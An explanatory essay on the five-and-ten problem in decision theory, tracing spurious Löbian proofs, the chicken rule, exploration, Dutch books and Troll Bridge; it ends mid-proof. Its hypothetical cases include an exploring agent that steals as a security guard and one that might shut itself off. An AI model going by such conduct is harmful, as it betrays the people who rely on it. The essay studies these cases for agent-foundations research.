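# The Five-and-Ten Problem in "Embedded Agency" and the Problem of Counterfactuals

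## The puzzle and its proof: how an agent that knows itself takes the $5

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose its actions. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it ends up with. Obviously it should take the $10. Yet one can write a program that knows everything about its situation, makes no mistake in logic, and still takes the $5, however long it has to think, because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing.

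The best-known version of the puzzle comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey that Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They first published the relevant chapter on the forum LessWrong in October 2018, as *Decision Theory* (2018), and the comments beneath it contain some of the clearest explanations of the proof. The choice between the two bills isolates a difficulty with counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if something false were true. To choose between two actions, an agent has to compare what each would lead to, even though it will take only one of them.

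### Choosing from outside and from inside

Demski and Garrabrant draw the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which for him is a function that turns button presses into pictures on a screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, since he is not in it. Choosing well is then easy to define. If f(a) is the result of action a, Alexei picks the a for which f(a) is highest. Most formal theories of rational choice assume that the agent is in Alexei's position.

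Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she reasons about, acts on and is trying to improve, with no fixed boundary between the two. She isn't given a function f. Her action is one more fact about the world, and she may be able to work it out like any other. Once she has worked out that she will take the $5, a world in which she takes the $10 contradicts something she knows, instead of being another input to the same function.

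People who set decision puzzles rarely notice this, because they are outside the puzzle. They describe the two bills and an agent, and if the agent does badly, they try a different one. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, anyone who can swap agents in this way has already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder that different agents can fit into, and making that division is most of the difficulty. Emmy would have to make it herself, from inside the universe she is dividing.

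### What "if I took the $10" can mean

We could try to resolve the puzzle by using an interpretation of "if" from probability theory, logic or the study of causation, but each has problems when the agent is a program that knows its own code.

On the reading from probability theory, the agent supposes that it learns it has taken the $10 and asks what else it should then believe. This is conditioning, which evidential decision theory uses, and its formula is P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, show how this can differ from the question an agent needs to ask. In their example, a rational agent must pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learned that she picked up the $1, you would suspect a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken the $1 in her actual situation, she would just be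 poorer. The formula also divides by zero once the agent is certain that it will not take the $10.

In standard logic, "if A then B" is a material conditional, which is true whenever A is false. An agent that can prove it will not take the $10 can therefore prove that if it takes the $10 it gets $0, and equally that it gets $10, or a million. Such proofs can make an option look better or worse than it is. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, consider a program that always outputs "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". Suppose a procedure looks for the program's best option by searching for a proof that some output earns a given payoff, starting with the highest payoff and trying "Med" before "High". It picks "Med", because the program provably never outputs "Med" and so "if it outputs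 Med, the payoff is 3" is a theorem.

Causal decision theory treats the phrase as an intervention. One draws a graph of what causes what, finds the node for the agent's action, cuts it off from its causes, sets it to "take the $10", and follows the effects forward. With a suitable graph, this gives the right answer for the two bills. But a suitable graph is hard to get. An accurate description of a machine contains transistors, and somebody has to decide which of them make up "the action", which is again the boundary that Emmy cannot take for granted. Interventions also ignore connections that are logical rather than causal. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Mutual cooperation gives each 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the lone cooperator gets 0. An intervention on one program leaves the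 other cooperating with some fixed probability p, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, which is higher for every p. Many decision theorists accept that verdict. But the calculation relies on cases in which the two programs give different outputs, which is impossible because they are identical and deterministic.

That example also shows the limits of having the agent study only its surroundings and ignore its own source code. This shortcut works for the two bills, as Demski says in the comments on *Decision Theory*. But it doesn't produce the agent that researchers on this problem want, one that can recognise by reasoning alone that some other part of the world is running the same computation and will do the same thing.

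So counterfactuals about a known deterministic program seem to need another reading, the logical counterfactual (also called a counterlogical or counterpossible), whose "if" part is logically impossible. What a given program returns on a given input is a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a sum, since the program returns something else in no possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336 in all of them. People do seem to reason with such counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein note that one can describe how internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), and that this description would still seem right after a proof that P does not equal NP. Formal logic doesn't support this intuition, because a falsehood implies every statement, which leaves no reason to prefer one consequence over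 another.

### The puzzle before 2018

The idea that an agent should ask about the output of its own computation predates the five-and-ten problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). In his example, one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both about to multiply 123 by 456. You may know the complete physical state of each and still not know the answer, but when you see 56,088 on the Mars calculator, you also learn the Venus result. Yudkowsky proposed treating the result of the computation as a node in the causal graph and having the agent choose as if it were setting that node for every copy of itself. He left open how to build such graphs in general. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), from the same year, also had the agent evaluate what its algorithm does instead of what its body does.

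Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, turned this into code in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). His agent has its own source code and the world's. It looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns this action, the world returns that payoff", and then takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. He tried it on Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take either the first of two boxes or both. The second box holds $1,000, and a predictor has put $1,000,000 in the first only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone. The agent easily proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes one. Slepnev argued that the impossible premises do no harm. If the agent could derive a contradiction from "I take both boxes", it could also derive an enormous payoff from that premise. It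 would then take both boxes, the premise would be true, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

This protects the agent against absurdly good predictions about actions it will not take, but not against absurdly bad ones, which a commenter under the post soon described. Suppose action 1 yields 1000, action 2 yields 5, and the agent relies on a module for its mathematical beliefs. If the module outputs "action 1 leads to 1" and "action 2 leads to 5", the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent never took action 1. Slepnev concluded that such a module could output only true statements and still do harm. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), he called these predictions "silly" counterfactuals, as opposed to "serious" ones, and admitted that nobody could say exactly what separated the two.

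Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs threaten proof-searching agents, and he gives a worked case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). The world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else, the same payoffs he had used earlier that month in *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012). The agent receives proofs from a separate search program, checks them, and acts on any valid proof that some action is best. The search program looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. The proof it finds is valid, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.

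Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, used the name that has stuck and identified which agent designs are at risk. An agent that acts as soon as it has proved that an action reaches some fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7, is safe because it needs a true statement only about the action it takes. An agent that compares actions is at risk because it also uses a statement about an action it will not take. This includes a more modest design that Fallenstein called a "meliorizer", which keeps to a fallback action unless it can prove that another action is better. With the $10 as its fallback, a meliorizer can prove that the $5 is better and take it.

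In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its own decision function would be best, as an improvement on both evidential and causal decision theory. They conceded that it depends on counterpossible reasoning, which is reasoning about what would follow if something impossible were true. No satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and they called this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They considered the problem technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either that supposition or its opposite is presumably a contradiction. The comparison is limited because mathematicians don't know which of the two is the contradiction, whereas the agent in the five-and-ten problem can have a proof.

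### The agent, the universe and the proof

Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a meliorizer in Fallenstein's sense. In slightly reworded pseudocode, the agent A and the universe U are:

```
A():
    for a long, fixed time, look for proofs of statements like
        (A() = 5 → U() = x)  and  (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    found one in which x > y?   return 5
    found none?                 return 10

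U():
    if A() = 10:   return 10
    if A() = 5:    return 5
```

The arrow is the material conditional. Each program can refer to the other's source code, and the agent can also refer to its own. They do this by quining, a standard trick for writing programs that contain their own description. The design looks sensible because the agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is worth more. Since the $5 is not worth more, one expects the search to find no such proof.

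It does not, because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "is provable", □(□P → P) → □P. So the system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for statements P that it can prove anyway, not for every P, as one might have expected.

The proof of the theorem uses quining to construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". If L has a proof, the system can verify that proof and so prove "L is provable", and combining this with L gives P. So if L is provable, P is provable, and the system can prove this implication. The theorem assumes that the system also proves "if P is provable, then P". Together, the two implications give "if L is provable, then P", which is L. So L is provable, the system can prove that it is, and P follows.

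For the two bills, let P be the statement "A()=5 → U()=5, and A()=10 → U()=0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent, if it searches long enough, comes to a proof of P. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so x > y, and the agent returns 5.
3. Since A()=5, the code of the universe gives U()=5. That makes the half of P about the $5 true.
4. Since A()=5, "A()=10" is false, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true. So "A()=10 → U()=0" is true as well, and P holds.
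5. Hence, if P is provable, P is true. Nothing in lines 1 to 4 goes beyond the two source codes and ordinary logic, so the proof system can carry out the same reasoning and prove "if P is provable, then P".
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

*Embedded Agency* has a wording error at line 4, where it says that a false proposition implies everything, including that the universe outputs 5. As the commenter TurnTrout noted under the forum version, P needs the conclusion that the universe outputs 0. The error doesn't affect the argument. Line 2 also has a technical gap, because Löb's theorem in its usual form concerns proofs of any length and this agent stops after a fixed time. A rigorous version needs either a form of the theorem for bounded proofs or an agent with an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement is provable.

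Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 yields nothing, and this statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. When the agent reasons with something other than proofs, they call it a spurious counterfactual. The agent believes nothing false. It can even prove the sensible statement, "A()=10 → U()=10", directly from the code of the universe. That statement is compatible with the spurious one, and together they correctly imply that the agent does not take the $10.

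A commenter named Ian Televan objected that nothing has gone wrong, since nobody defined this program to pick the highest payoff and it does exactly what its code specifies. Demski replied that the design is at fault, because the program takes 5 where 10 is better, yet it would look reasonable to a programmer who had never heard of spurious proofs. He added that something like it was once "seriously proposed". That is plausible, since Slepnev offered a similar agent in 2010 as a workable account of "could".

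### Why the same argument does not yield the $10

Readers of the proof tend to ask why it doesn't work equally well for taking the $10. Let Q be "A()=5 → U()=0, and A()=10 → U()=10". If the agent took the $10, Q would be true, its first half vacuously. So it seems that a proof of Q would make the agent take the $10, which would make Q true. Löb's theorem would then give a proof of Q, and the agent would have to take both bills. Eigil Rischel raised this in the comments on *Decision Theory* and suspected that the system was inconsistent.

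The argument for Q fails at line 2. A proof of P makes the agent return 5, because the code responds to any proof that favours the $5, but no line of the code responds to a proof of Q. The agent returns 10 only if it finds no proof in favour of the $5, so the step from "Q is provable" to "the agent returns 10" also requires that no such proof exists alongside the proof of Q. We can see that a consistent system could not contain both proofs, because together they would imply that the agent takes neither bill. But the agent's system would have to prove this about itself, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The system therefore never proves "if Q is provable, then Q", so Löb's theorem cannot be applied. Rischel reached much the same diagnosis after an exchange with another commenter, Gurkenglas: finding no proof for the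 $5 seems easier than finding a proof for the $10, but it is not provably easier.

The bias towards the $5 thus comes entirely from the code. Demski and Garrabrant concede that they "slightly cheated" by making taking the $5 the action that a proof triggers and taking the $10 the default. If the roles were reversed, the same reasoning would lead the agent to take the $10, which would be the right choice, but only by luck.

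### The order of the search

A fairer design has no default. The agent searches for proofs about which action leads to which payoff, and takes the better action according to the ones it finds first. The result then depends on the order of the search, and the natural order is to try short proofs before long ones. This works in the simple universe, where it takes only a few lines to prove that 5 leads to 5 and 10 leads to 10, so the agent finds those proofs first and takes the $10. A longer search would not find the spurious proof either. Since the agent takes the $10 and receives $10, "A()=10 → U()=0" is false, and a sound system has no proof of it.

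Slepnev described in 2012 how to make the universe harder to predict without changing its payoffs, by having it run a long calculation before it pays out the 10. A non-spurious proof that taking the $10 leads to 10 has to follow that calculation, so the proof gets longer as the calculation does. A spurious proof relies on "the agent does not take the $10" and skips the calculation, so its length barely changes. Once the calculation is long enough, the spurious proof is shorter, and the agent takes the $5. If the branch with the calculation pays 0 instead of 10, the agent may make the right choice because of a spurious proof, and an observer who checked only its choices would not notice the problem.

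*UDT with Known Search Order* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent that has an oracle for provability and knows its own search order. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs, checks whether "this action leads to this payoff" is provable, and keeps the first payoff for which it is. The paper proves that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoff of each action and the first payoff on each list. If the list for the $10 starts with 0 and the list for the $5 starts with 5, the agent takes the $5, but if the list for the $10 starts with 10, it takes the $10. The only ordering that guarantees the best result in every universe of this kind starts each list with the highest possible payoff. This has the same effect as the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will not take an action takes it at once.

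When an agent acts on what it proves about itself, the order in which it searches for proofs affects which theorems are true. Few programmers would think to check for this. As Demski remarked in the 2018 comments thread, people who build theorem provers usually picture the proofs as a fixed set that the program searches, so they don't expect the order to have this effect.

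## 2018: why conditioning, uncertainty and exploration do not repair it

The agent in the proof reasons with material conditionals. An obvious repair is to have it reason with probabilities instead. Demski and Garrabrant consider this repair on its own, then with some uncertainty added, and finally with random experiments.

### Conditioning on an action that will not happen

Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $5. To value the $10, it asks how likely it is to receive $10 given that it takes the $10:

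P(receives $10 | takes $10) = P(receives $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

The expression has no value, not even a low one that more evidence could raise, so the agent cannot compare the bills. A programmer could assign it a fixed number, but if that number is below 5, the agent takes the $5 and never finds out that the number was wrong.

In the standard Bayesian model, such certainty is hard to avoid. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a probability distribution assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, and a deterministic program's output is a logical truth about its code. A Bayesian agent that knows its own code therefore knows its action before it has compared the options. Real reasoners don't work out every consequence of what they know, but they may still work out this one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) makes the same point about deterministic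 worlds in general, where every action except the one the agent will take has probability zero given an accurate enough description of the world.

A commenter, TAG, objected under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* that false suppositions are harmless in themselves, since one can reason sensibly from them as long as they don't contradict one's other assumptions. Demski agreed and said he had meant suppositions the agent can show to be false. This suggests keeping the agent uncertain about what it will do.

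### A little uncertainty

People who propose uncertainty as a fix usually argue that an AI may know its source code perfectly but not the hardware that runs it, so every action keeps some small probability and conditioning on it no longer means dividing by zero. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this fix often fails.

One problem with adding uncertainty is that the spurious proof can survive it. Suppose the agent is only 95% sure that it faces a five-and-ten problem. It can still prove, by the Löbian argument, that if it faces one, taking the $10 yields nothing. Suppose also that in the remaining 5% of cases it correctly values each bill at face value. Then it values the $10 at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the $5 at 5, so it takes the $5.

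The other reason is that a conditional probability can be well defined and still be useless for choosing an action. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and the damage would have many other bad consequences. Suppose, for illustration, that the left path is worth 5, the right path 10 and the damage −100, and that a ray strikes with probability q. The agent goes right only when a ray has struck, so the probability of damage given that it goes right is q/q = 1. The conditional value of going right is therefore 10 − 100 = −90, against 5 for going left, so the agent goes left even though the right path is better.

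Making the ray rarer doesn't help, because q cancels. The −90 comes almost entirely from the damage, so the agent learns very little about the path from it. The agent isn't mistaken about anything, since it would be damaged in every case in which it went right. An agent with the opposite habit, which goes right unless a ray sends it left, would value right at 10 and left at 5 − 100 = −95, and it would be equally accurate. Under conditioning, each habit makes its own usual action look better, so an agent with the worse habit has no reason to change.

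Soares and Fallenstein had used a similar case in 2015 to argue that conditioning on an action takes into account whatever could cause the agent to take it, even if that has nothing to do with what the action would achieve. They considered this, rather than the zero probabilities, the main problem. If their agent took the best action, it would infer that cosmic rays had compromised it and would pay a large sum to have itself reset.

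Nate Soares gave a version in dollars in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited email exchange with an anonymous correspondent. An agent can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of making it do the opposite of what it would normally do, after which it would need a $1,000 hospital visit. The agent knows that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray has hit it. If it follows evidential decision theory, it reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1.

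Soares argues that nobody can rig the example against every agent, even though it tells the agent that it will choose badly. An agent that follows causal decision theory sees that its choice has no effect on cosmic rays and takes the $100, so the supposed fact about its behaviour is false. The description is consistent for an agent that conditions on its action, but not for this one. Soares concludes that the purpose of running a decision procedure is to make bad outcomes inconsistent, and that an agent that conditions on its action fails at this because it accepts self-fulfilling prophecies.

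### Trying each action at random

The cosmic-ray agent would value the right path properly if it sometimes went right while undamaged. Suppose it does so one time in a thousand, and cosmic rays damage it one time in a million. Then only about one right turn in a thousand follows damage, and the conditional value of going right rises from −90 to about 9.9.

In ε-exploration, the agent takes each action with at least a small probability ε. If it plays similar games often enough, it gets real data about every action and can learn what each leads to. Most of what Demski and Garrabrant write about exploration in their survey dates from their August 2020 revision. The first version had only a few sentences on it, according to the list of changes in *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* (2020).

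Exploration works only if the agent cannot foresee when it will explore. If it could prove that this is an ordinary round, it would again be certain of its action, and the spurious reasoning would return. It could also wrongly conclude from its data that taking the $10 bill yields 10 in exploration rounds but nothing in ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant therefore suggest that the agent explore by taking a different action whenever it is too sure of which one it will take, which is a probabilistic version of the chicken rule.

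Exploration also carries a risk that doesn't arise in the choice between the two bills. Garrabrant pointed out in the comments on *Decision Theory* that an agent that keeps trying everything will eventually try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. It could instead explore very rarely and learn from simulated worlds in which its random numbers came out differently. But that is safe only if nothing else in the environment also learns from those worlds, an assumption he called "not very embedded".

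Even with unlimited safe exploration, an agent can learn the wrong lesson from its data. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone too honest to steal, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the agent's source code. Suppose that an honest guard earns 50 and a theft adds 20. The interviewer sees that the agent is normally honest and hires it. One day it steals at random, which the interviewer could not have predicted and may not think worth punishing, and it ends up with 70. In its data, stealing now earns more than honesty. But if it adopts a policy of stealing, the next interviewer finds this in its code and doesn't hire it, so it gets 0. The agent correctly measured what a normally honest guard earns by stealing without warning, but it needed to know what a guard who steals as a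 rule would earn.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Suppose an agent normally takes one box but takes both on rare random occasions that the predictor cannot foresee. On those occasions it gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so it learns to take both, and from then on the predictor leaves the box that held the $1,000,000 empty. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "Newcomblike problems" for cases in which some other part of the world behaves like the agent because it is a copy, a similar agent or a good model of it. One idea is that an agent fully controls what its exact copies do and has less control over agents that resemble it, but Demski and Garrabrant don't know how to make this precise. Exploration also depends on the agent not knowing its own action in advance, and a predictor can remove that ignorance by telling the agent what it is about to do.

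### An infinitesimal chance of each action

Gurkenglas, a commenter on *Decision Theory*, thought that a small enough amount of uncertainty could still solve the original problem. In Gurkenglas's design, the agent chooses a probability for each bill instead of choosing a bill. Each probability must be at least ε, an infinitesimal, which is a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number. The agent searches for a proof that its payoff is a particular linear function of these probabilities, then picks the probabilities that maximize that function.

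Suppose the agent finds a proof of the spurious function, on which the $5 is worth 5 and the $10 is worth 0. It puts as much probability as it can on the $5 and expects (1−ε)·5 + ε·0 = 5−5ε. But taking the $10 yields 10, so the agent's actual expected payoff is (1−ε)·5 + ε·10 = 5+5ε. The function it proved is therefore false. Applying Löb's theorem requires that the function be true if it is provable, and that requirement fails here.

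Garrabrant replied that this was exploration and not just uncertainty, since the agent really does take the $10 with some probability. Gurkenglas answered that events with infinitesimal probability never happen and are there only to prevent division by zero. In that case, Garrabrant said, the agent has a private source of random bits and a promise that those bits change nothing else in the world. Supplying both already gives the agent a causal counterfactual, in which its action varies and everything else stays fixed. Garrabrant agreed that this would let one implement causal decision theory.

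He also questioned the linear function. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if the choices match. Suppose the opponent can predict the agent's probability p of choosing heads, though not the choice itself, and picks heads when p is below 1/2 and tails otherwise. The agent's chance of winning is then p when p is below 1/2 and 1−p otherwise, which is not linear in p. Gurkenglas proposed treating each value of p as a separate action, with the payoff linear in mixtures of these actions, and this gives the correct answer of 1/2. Garrabrant objected that the agent must first know that this game calls for the more elaborate treatment, which requires already knowing how its choice controls the opponent's prediction.

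Garrabrant's main counterexample adds a twin with the same source code as the agent. Each chooses between the $5 and the $10, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Let p now be the agent's probability of taking the $10. The agent can prove that the twin will make the same choice, which makes the agent's expected payoff 5+5p. But by Löb's theorem it can also prove that the twin takes the $5, which makes the payoff 5−5p, since taking the $10 would then earn nothing. The design has no rule for two conflicting payoff functions, so Garrabrant assumed that the agent falls back on the $5. Then a proof that the twin takes the $5 would lead both to take the $5, which is the premise Löb's theorem needs.

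The agent disregards any proof about its own action, on the grounds that it always has some chance of acting otherwise. It does not disregard the proof about its twin, because the twin is outside the agent. Garrabrant argued that the proposal relies on a separation between agent and environment that had been "snuck in" and could be drawn in the wrong place.

Gurkenglas replied that the twin has random bits too, so the agent cannot prove that the two will match. They match with probability 1−2ε+2ε², and the expected payoff is (1−ε)²·10 + ε²·5, which is nearly 10. But this calculation assumes that both aim for the $10. If the agent takes the $10 with probability p and the twin takes it with probability q, the agent's payoff is 10pq + 5(1−p)(1−q). When q varies with p, the agent does best to take the $10 almost always. When q stays fixed near zero, the payoff is close to 5−5p, and taking the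 $5 is better. The random bits make both calculations well defined, but the agent still has to decide whether its twin's choice varies with its own.

Garrabrant thought that something like the chicken rule was a better place to start, and that an agent with such a rule would hardly need the rest of the design. But he also saw a weakness in the rule, which researchers developed for systems that prove every consequence of what they prove. A practical theorem prover might prove "I take the $5 and 1+1=2" without ever proving "I take the $5", and the loop could run through the longer statement.

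### The view from outside

Whenever people state a decision problem, they draw the boundary that Garrabrant objected to. Demski and Garrabrant think this may be why correct counterfactuals for the two bills seem so easy to write down from outside.

Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals and that the people who set these problems are fooling themselves. They think that even if counterfactuals are subjective and each agent invents its own, we would still need to explain how real agents invent ones that lead them to choose well.

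A commenter called Shmi wanted to do without counterfactuals. On this view, an agent examines its own algorithm, sees that it takes the $10, and stops there. An agent that took the $5 would be a different agent, so the question of what would happen if this one took it doesn't arise. Shmi said that accepting this means giving up the delusion that we make conscious decisions. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, asked what the agent should do if the examination shows that it takes the $5. Shmi thought this could happen only if the examination was faulty, in which case the agent needed a better method of analysis. Nesov argued that for the result to influence the decision, the agent needs a response ready for every result it might get, including those that will turn out to be impossible. For example, the agent could respond to "you take the $5" by taking the $10, which ensures that a correct examination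 never gives that result.

Soares had made a related point in the MIRI exchange. A deterministic algorithm that considers several actions and takes one must reason about impossible situations, so doing so is not an objection to the algorithm. The difficulty is specifying which impossible situations it should consider.

In a comment on MIRI's blog, which Rob Bensinger copied to *Decision Theory*, Konstantin Surkov wrote that people reason about their own actions and still take the $10 without difficulty. He asked which part of their reasoning resists formalisation. Demski replied by asking what you would imagine if you knew that you were going to take the $10 and wondered about taking the $5. If you think only of the external consequences, you imagine having $5. If you also think about yourself, you may reach an absurd conclusion, for example that you would have to be blind. This does no harm,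 because the conclusion is about the worse option and you take the $10 anyway. But a formal agent can be in a position where it knows that it is taking the $5 and its absurd predictions are about the $10.

Ian Televan, who had defended the proof-searching program, later described his own reasoning in similar terms. When he imagines choosing the worse option, he is "selectively blind" to the fact that he would never choose it. Demski accepted the description and said that the task was to formalise this blindness so that it reliably gives good results. David Manheim suggested that people reason about a simplified model of themselves, built partly from other people's experience. For example, someone with a report due in the morning can rule out working all night and then driving to deliver it because they have heard what happens to exhausted drivers. An AI would not at first have such a record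 of similar systems to learn from. Manheim's account of where people get their counterfactuals is plausible, but it doesn't specify which facts about oneself the simplified model should leave out.

### Why the authors think it matters for AI

Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2015 that testing cannot show that a very capable system will decide well in situations its designers never imagined, so the designers need to understand why its method of deciding should work. They cited an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm, meant to evolve an oscillating circuit, instead turned the circuit tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. They argued that someone who cannot define the best decision even in theory is probably not ready to build a system that approximates it.

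Demski and Garrabrant make a more indirect argument. The two bills matter to them because even a trivial choice, with every fact known, shows that something is confused in the usual idea of what an action leads to. They don't expect intelligent machines to get into trouble by deducing their own actions, or anyone to write future AI in formal logic, and they aren't predicting that real systems will fail because they are "bad at counterfactuals". In *Embedded Curiosities*, MIRI's afterword to the series, they worry that developers will still have "confused and incomplete basic concepts" of agency when they try to build powerful systems. Those concepts treat the agent as separate from its environment, and Demski and Garrabrant expect this approximation to get worse as systems become more capable.

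This argument is hard to test because it doesn't connect the puzzle to any particular failure, and Demski and Garrabrant leave aside the longer debate about which conceptual advances AI safety needs. They don't expect researchers to clear up the confusion simply by making AI more capable. Evolution produced human brains through brute-force search, with no theory of these problems, and engineers might likewise build capable systems before they have one. Demski and Garrabrant want the theory so that the people who build such systems can analyse their internal workings and have grounds for confidence in how they will behave.

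## 2019 to 2021: should counterfactual expectations equal conditional ones?

For agents that search for proofs, researchers already had a fix, which Demski calls proof-based decision theory. The agent looks for every provable statement of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff", scores each action by the highest payoff proved for it, and takes the action with the highest score. Even if the agent found a spurious proof that taking the $10 yields nothing, it could also prove from the code of the universe that taking the $10 yields 10, and it would use the higher figure. The spurious proof would therefore not make the agent take the $5, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails.

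The chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action it proves it will not take, guards against the same danger more directly. An agent that follows this rule and has consistent logic can never prove what it will do, because such a proof would lead it to do something else. An agent that uses probabilities can follow a similar rule by taking any action it gives probability zero.

That makes conditional expectations available for every action, but it doesn't show that an agent should act on them. In 2019 Demski argued that it should, or at least that its counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones.

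### Selling bets to an agent whose expectations differ

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time and that together lose it money whatever happens. In *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), Demski built one against causal decision theory (CDT) from a puzzle called Death in Damascus. An agent can stay in the city or run, and Death, who predicts it perfectly, will be waiting wherever it goes. If the agent follows CDT and is equally likely to stay or run, it treats Death's location as fixed and expects to survive half the time. So as it acts, it pays 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it lives. Once it has acted, it reasons from the evidence again and sees no chance of living, so it accepts 0.5 in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if it lives. The two payments of 3 cancel, and the agent has lost 0.5.

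Demski replaced this in October 2020 with a more general construction, which we can apply to a small version of Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1. The big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one in five chance that it will take only the big box. It expects $10 conditional on doing so. But if it treats the contents as already fixed, it gives the big box a one in five chance of being full, so its counterfactual expectation for taking only that box is $2.

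1. Before the choice, a bookmaker offers a ticket for $1. The ticket counts only if the agent takes the big box alone, and it then pays whatever was in the box minus $2. The agent isn't choosing a box yet, so it values the ticket by ordinary conditional probability, at 1/5 × (10 − 2) = $1.60, and buys it.
2. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 50 cents. If the agent is considering the big box alone, it now uses its counterfactual expectation, on which the ticket is worth 2 − 2 = 0, so selling looks better. If it is considering both boxes, the ticket is void, and selling looks better again.

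The agent loses 50 cents whichever action it takes, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know its choice. The construction works for any gap between the two expectations, in either direction. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) independently describes a single choice on which a causal decision theorist loses money in expectation, and extends it to a Dutch book over time.

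Demski rejected the defense that the agent has learned what it is doing by the second step. Demski replied that it has only considered an action, and that an agent that will want to sell the ticket whatever it learns should not have bought it. Diffractor, commenting on the first version, raised a different problem, that a bet can change the decision it is attached to. Suppose going left is worth 0, going right −10 and a cosmic-ray strike −1000, and the agent goes right only when a ray has struck. A bet that costs 1 and pays 12 for going right undamaged makes the right path the best choice, so going right is no longer evidence of damage. Demski answered by shrinking the bets to about a millionth of a unit, too little to affect the choice.

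The more serious limitation is that the ticket's value is the size of the gap multiplied by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it will take both boxes, the ticket is worthless to it, so the bookmaker cannot sell it one. The argument therefore does not apply to the agent in the five-and-ten problem, which knows that it will take the $5 and has an absurd belief about the $10. It applies only after something like the chicken rule has made the agent unsure of its own action.

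Even exploration cannot always supply that uncertainty. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), Demski considers a Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which the predictor fills the large box only if it foresees that the agent will leave the small one. An agent that sees a full large box never takes both, so it can believe anything about what taking both would bring. Demski thought at the time that such cases undermined the claim that counterfactual and conditional expectations are equal, and pointed towards updateless decision theory instead. He has since withdrawn his support for that direction but still accepts most of the observations behind it.

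### Troll Bridge

By 2020 Demski had stopped treating the Dutch book as a reason to act directly on conditional expectations, because of a problem that Sam Eisenstat devised. Eisenstat's original version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, was a reply to Garrabrant's suggestion that proof lengths might indicate which counterfactuals are genuine. Demski retold it as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019).

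An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and the payoffs are:

```
U():
    if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent:   return -10
    if the agent crosses and PA is consistent:     return +10
    if the agent does not cross:                   return 0
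```

The agent uses proof-based decision theory, which handles the five-and-ten problem. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose C is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
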